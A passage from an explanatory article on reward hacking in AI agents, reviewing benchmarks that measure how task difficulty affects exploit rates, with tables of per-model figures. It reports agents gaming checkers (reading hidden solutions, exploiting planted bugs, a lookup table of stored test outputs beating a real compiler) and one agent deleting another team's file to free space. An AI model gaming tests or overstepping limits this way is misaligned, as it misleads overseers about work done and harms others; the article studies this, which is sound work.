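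Removing a file with the answers closes a loophole and lowers *ℓ*, while a grader that recalculates the results makes a fabricated submission fail, which lowers *q*. On hard tasks, the suspicion rule suggests that a developer would have to close nearly all loopholes to remove the incentive to exploit the checker. The models in this test had not trained in the hardened environment, so the lower rate doesn't show which exploits they would find if they trained there.

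### Making tasks harder while the exploit stays available

Two benchmarks from May 2026 made tasks harder and left the loopholes in place, using models that had finished training.

Thaman had each model work on ten versions of each of four kinds of task: data processing, searching logs, speeding up programs and reconstructing damaged data sets. Each model also did 35 chains of one to seven linked tasks. Across the 13 models, the exploit rate rose by 1.2 to 8.4 percentage points from the standard to the hard versions.

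The increase for a single model can be too small to be reliable. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5's increase from 0% to 1.8% isn't statistically significant. The increase across all 13 models is stronger evidence, because it would be very unlikely if difficulty made no difference. But the models all faced the same tasks, so some feature of the hard versions other than difficulty could have encouraged exploits in every model.

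The hard versions have two to ten times as much data, more decoys, tighter limits, adversarial inputs, stricter output formats and more hidden checks. Some of these changes could raise the measured exploit rate for reasons other than difficulty. For example, decoy files add to the files an agent shouldn't open, and the benchmark counts reading certain files outside the task as an exploit.

A longer task also gives an agent more opportunities to exploit the checker. If a model has the same chance of starting an exploit at every tool call, whatever the difficulty, we can predict its exploit rate on the hard version from its rate on the standard one. The last column shows these predictions, assuming 12 calls for the standard version and 23 for the hard one. They are rough because the call counts are medians for successful honest runs across all models.

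| Model | Standard | Hard | Hard rate if the chance per call stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% | 24.9% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% | 21.4% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% | 12.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% | 7.3% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% | 1.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 1.8% | 0% |

The extra length alone is enough to explain the increase for the models that exploit most, but not for those that rarely exploit. GPT-4o's rate, for example, more than quadrupled, while its number of opportunities only doubled. Harder tasks seem to make these models more likely to exploit a given opportunity, though their rates are based on very few exploits.

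Thaman's chains of tasks point to another cause. Exploits were rare in chains of one or two tasks, increased moderately up to four, jumped at five and then leveled off. In all four kinds of task, the fifth step is the first that the grader checks against data the agent can't see, so the agent can test its own work before then. Thaman suggests that agents turn to shortcuts when they have to submit something they can't verify. If so, part of the apparent effect of difficulty is an effect of uncertainty, which would also be higher on the hard versions because they add hidden checks.

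#### Puzzles with five levels of difficulty

The difficulty test in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* is cleaner because it changed one setting in each puzzle. Wordle allowed six guesses at the easiest level and two at the hardest. Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one, went from three disks to seven. The 15-puzzle, a sliding-tile game, started 5 random moves from the solution at the easiest level and 50 at the hardest.

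In Tower of Hanoi, a planted bug let the player put any disk on any other. Three disks take at least 7 moves without the bug and 5 with it, while seven disks take at least 127 without it and 13 with it. Going from three disks to seven makes the honest solution about 18 times as long but the exploit less than three times as long.

Each model played each puzzle only ten times at each level, so one exploit changes a rate by 10 percentage points, and a rate of 30% has a standard error of about 14 points. The rise in exploits across most models and puzzles is therefore more reliable than any one model's curve.

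It is also debatable how many of these actions were deliberate exploits. The prompt gave the models access to the files, told them that file operations didn't count as turns, and didn't forbid reading the solution. Forbidding exploits lowered their rate in all five models but did not bring it to zero. Some models may also have triggered a bug by mistake. An honest attempt at the seven-disk puzzle takes many more moves than one at the three-disk puzzle, so it offers more chances for an accidental illegal move.

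#### Larger programs

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build 30 systems, from a small JSON parser to an operating system kernel. The gap between visible and hidden test scores, measured at the 90th percentile of runs, grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size, though code size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Most of the gap didn't come from exploits. The agents typically built features that passed their own tests but didn't work together, such as database commands that failed when a query combined them.

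In one of the rare deliberate exploits, selection by pass rate favored a cheat on a hard task. The agent had to write a C compiler, and a search program kept whichever version passed the most visible tests. One version was a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Another was a 2,900-line table that recognized the test programs and printed their stored outputs. The search program selected the table because it passed 97% of the visible tests, though it passed none of the hidden ones. No model's parameters changed, but the selection compared the same two quantities as the basic argument, and the real compiler lost because the task was hard.

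#### Choices at test time and updates in training

Apart from that search, these benchmarks record what finished models choose to do, so in the two-strategy model they estimate how *e* varies with difficulty. The basic argument is about which way training moves *e*, and testing finished models can't show that. A model may use exploits on hard tasks because reinforcement learning rewarded them, but it may also have learned from human writing that people cut corners when they are stuck. A direct test would train copies of one model on sets of tasks that differ only in difficulty, with the same loophole throughout. Wong and colleagues came close to this with their easier LeetCode sets, where hacking was less common and started later.

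Thaman offers some indirect evidence about training by comparing DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which started from the same base model. DeepSeek trained V3 mainly by fine-tuning on example answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. V3 used exploits in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%, and the gap was at least 11 percentage points in all four kinds of task. Thaman notes that the two models differ in their whole training after the base model, so reinforcement learning is not the only possible cause. The comparison also doesn't show how difficulty affects exploitation, because it doesn't include how often honest attempts passed in R1-Zero's training.

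The difference between these two models is larger than the effect of the harder tasks on any single model, which was at most 8.4 points. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* found a similar spread in a larger set of 21 games. Averaged over four kinds of exploit, the rate ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. A model's rate for one kind of exploit poorly predicted its rate for another. GPT-5.4 never read a hidden solution but exploited a bug in 28% of its runs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro exploited a bug in 8% and read its opponent's private instructions in 34%.

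More recent models differ even more. Gray Swan, an AI security company, publishes its safety test results in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a measure of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The measure covers 20 models and averages the share of runs with cheating over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. The table combines Gray Swan's figure for Gemini 4 Neon with figures that Fakti.bg, a news site, reported from the same test.

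| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

All the models faced the same scenarios, so how hard the tasks are for people can't explain why one model cheated in fewer than 1% of runs and another in more than 60%. How hard the tasks are for each model could still explain part of the gap, because a weaker model fails more often and has more reason to look for a shortcut. Gray Swan's definition of cheating is also broader than passing a checker without solving the task. Faisal describes a scenario in which an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. That freed the space, but it crossed a boundary. A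 high rate on this test may therefore reflect carelessness about side effects as well as a tendency to exploit checkers.
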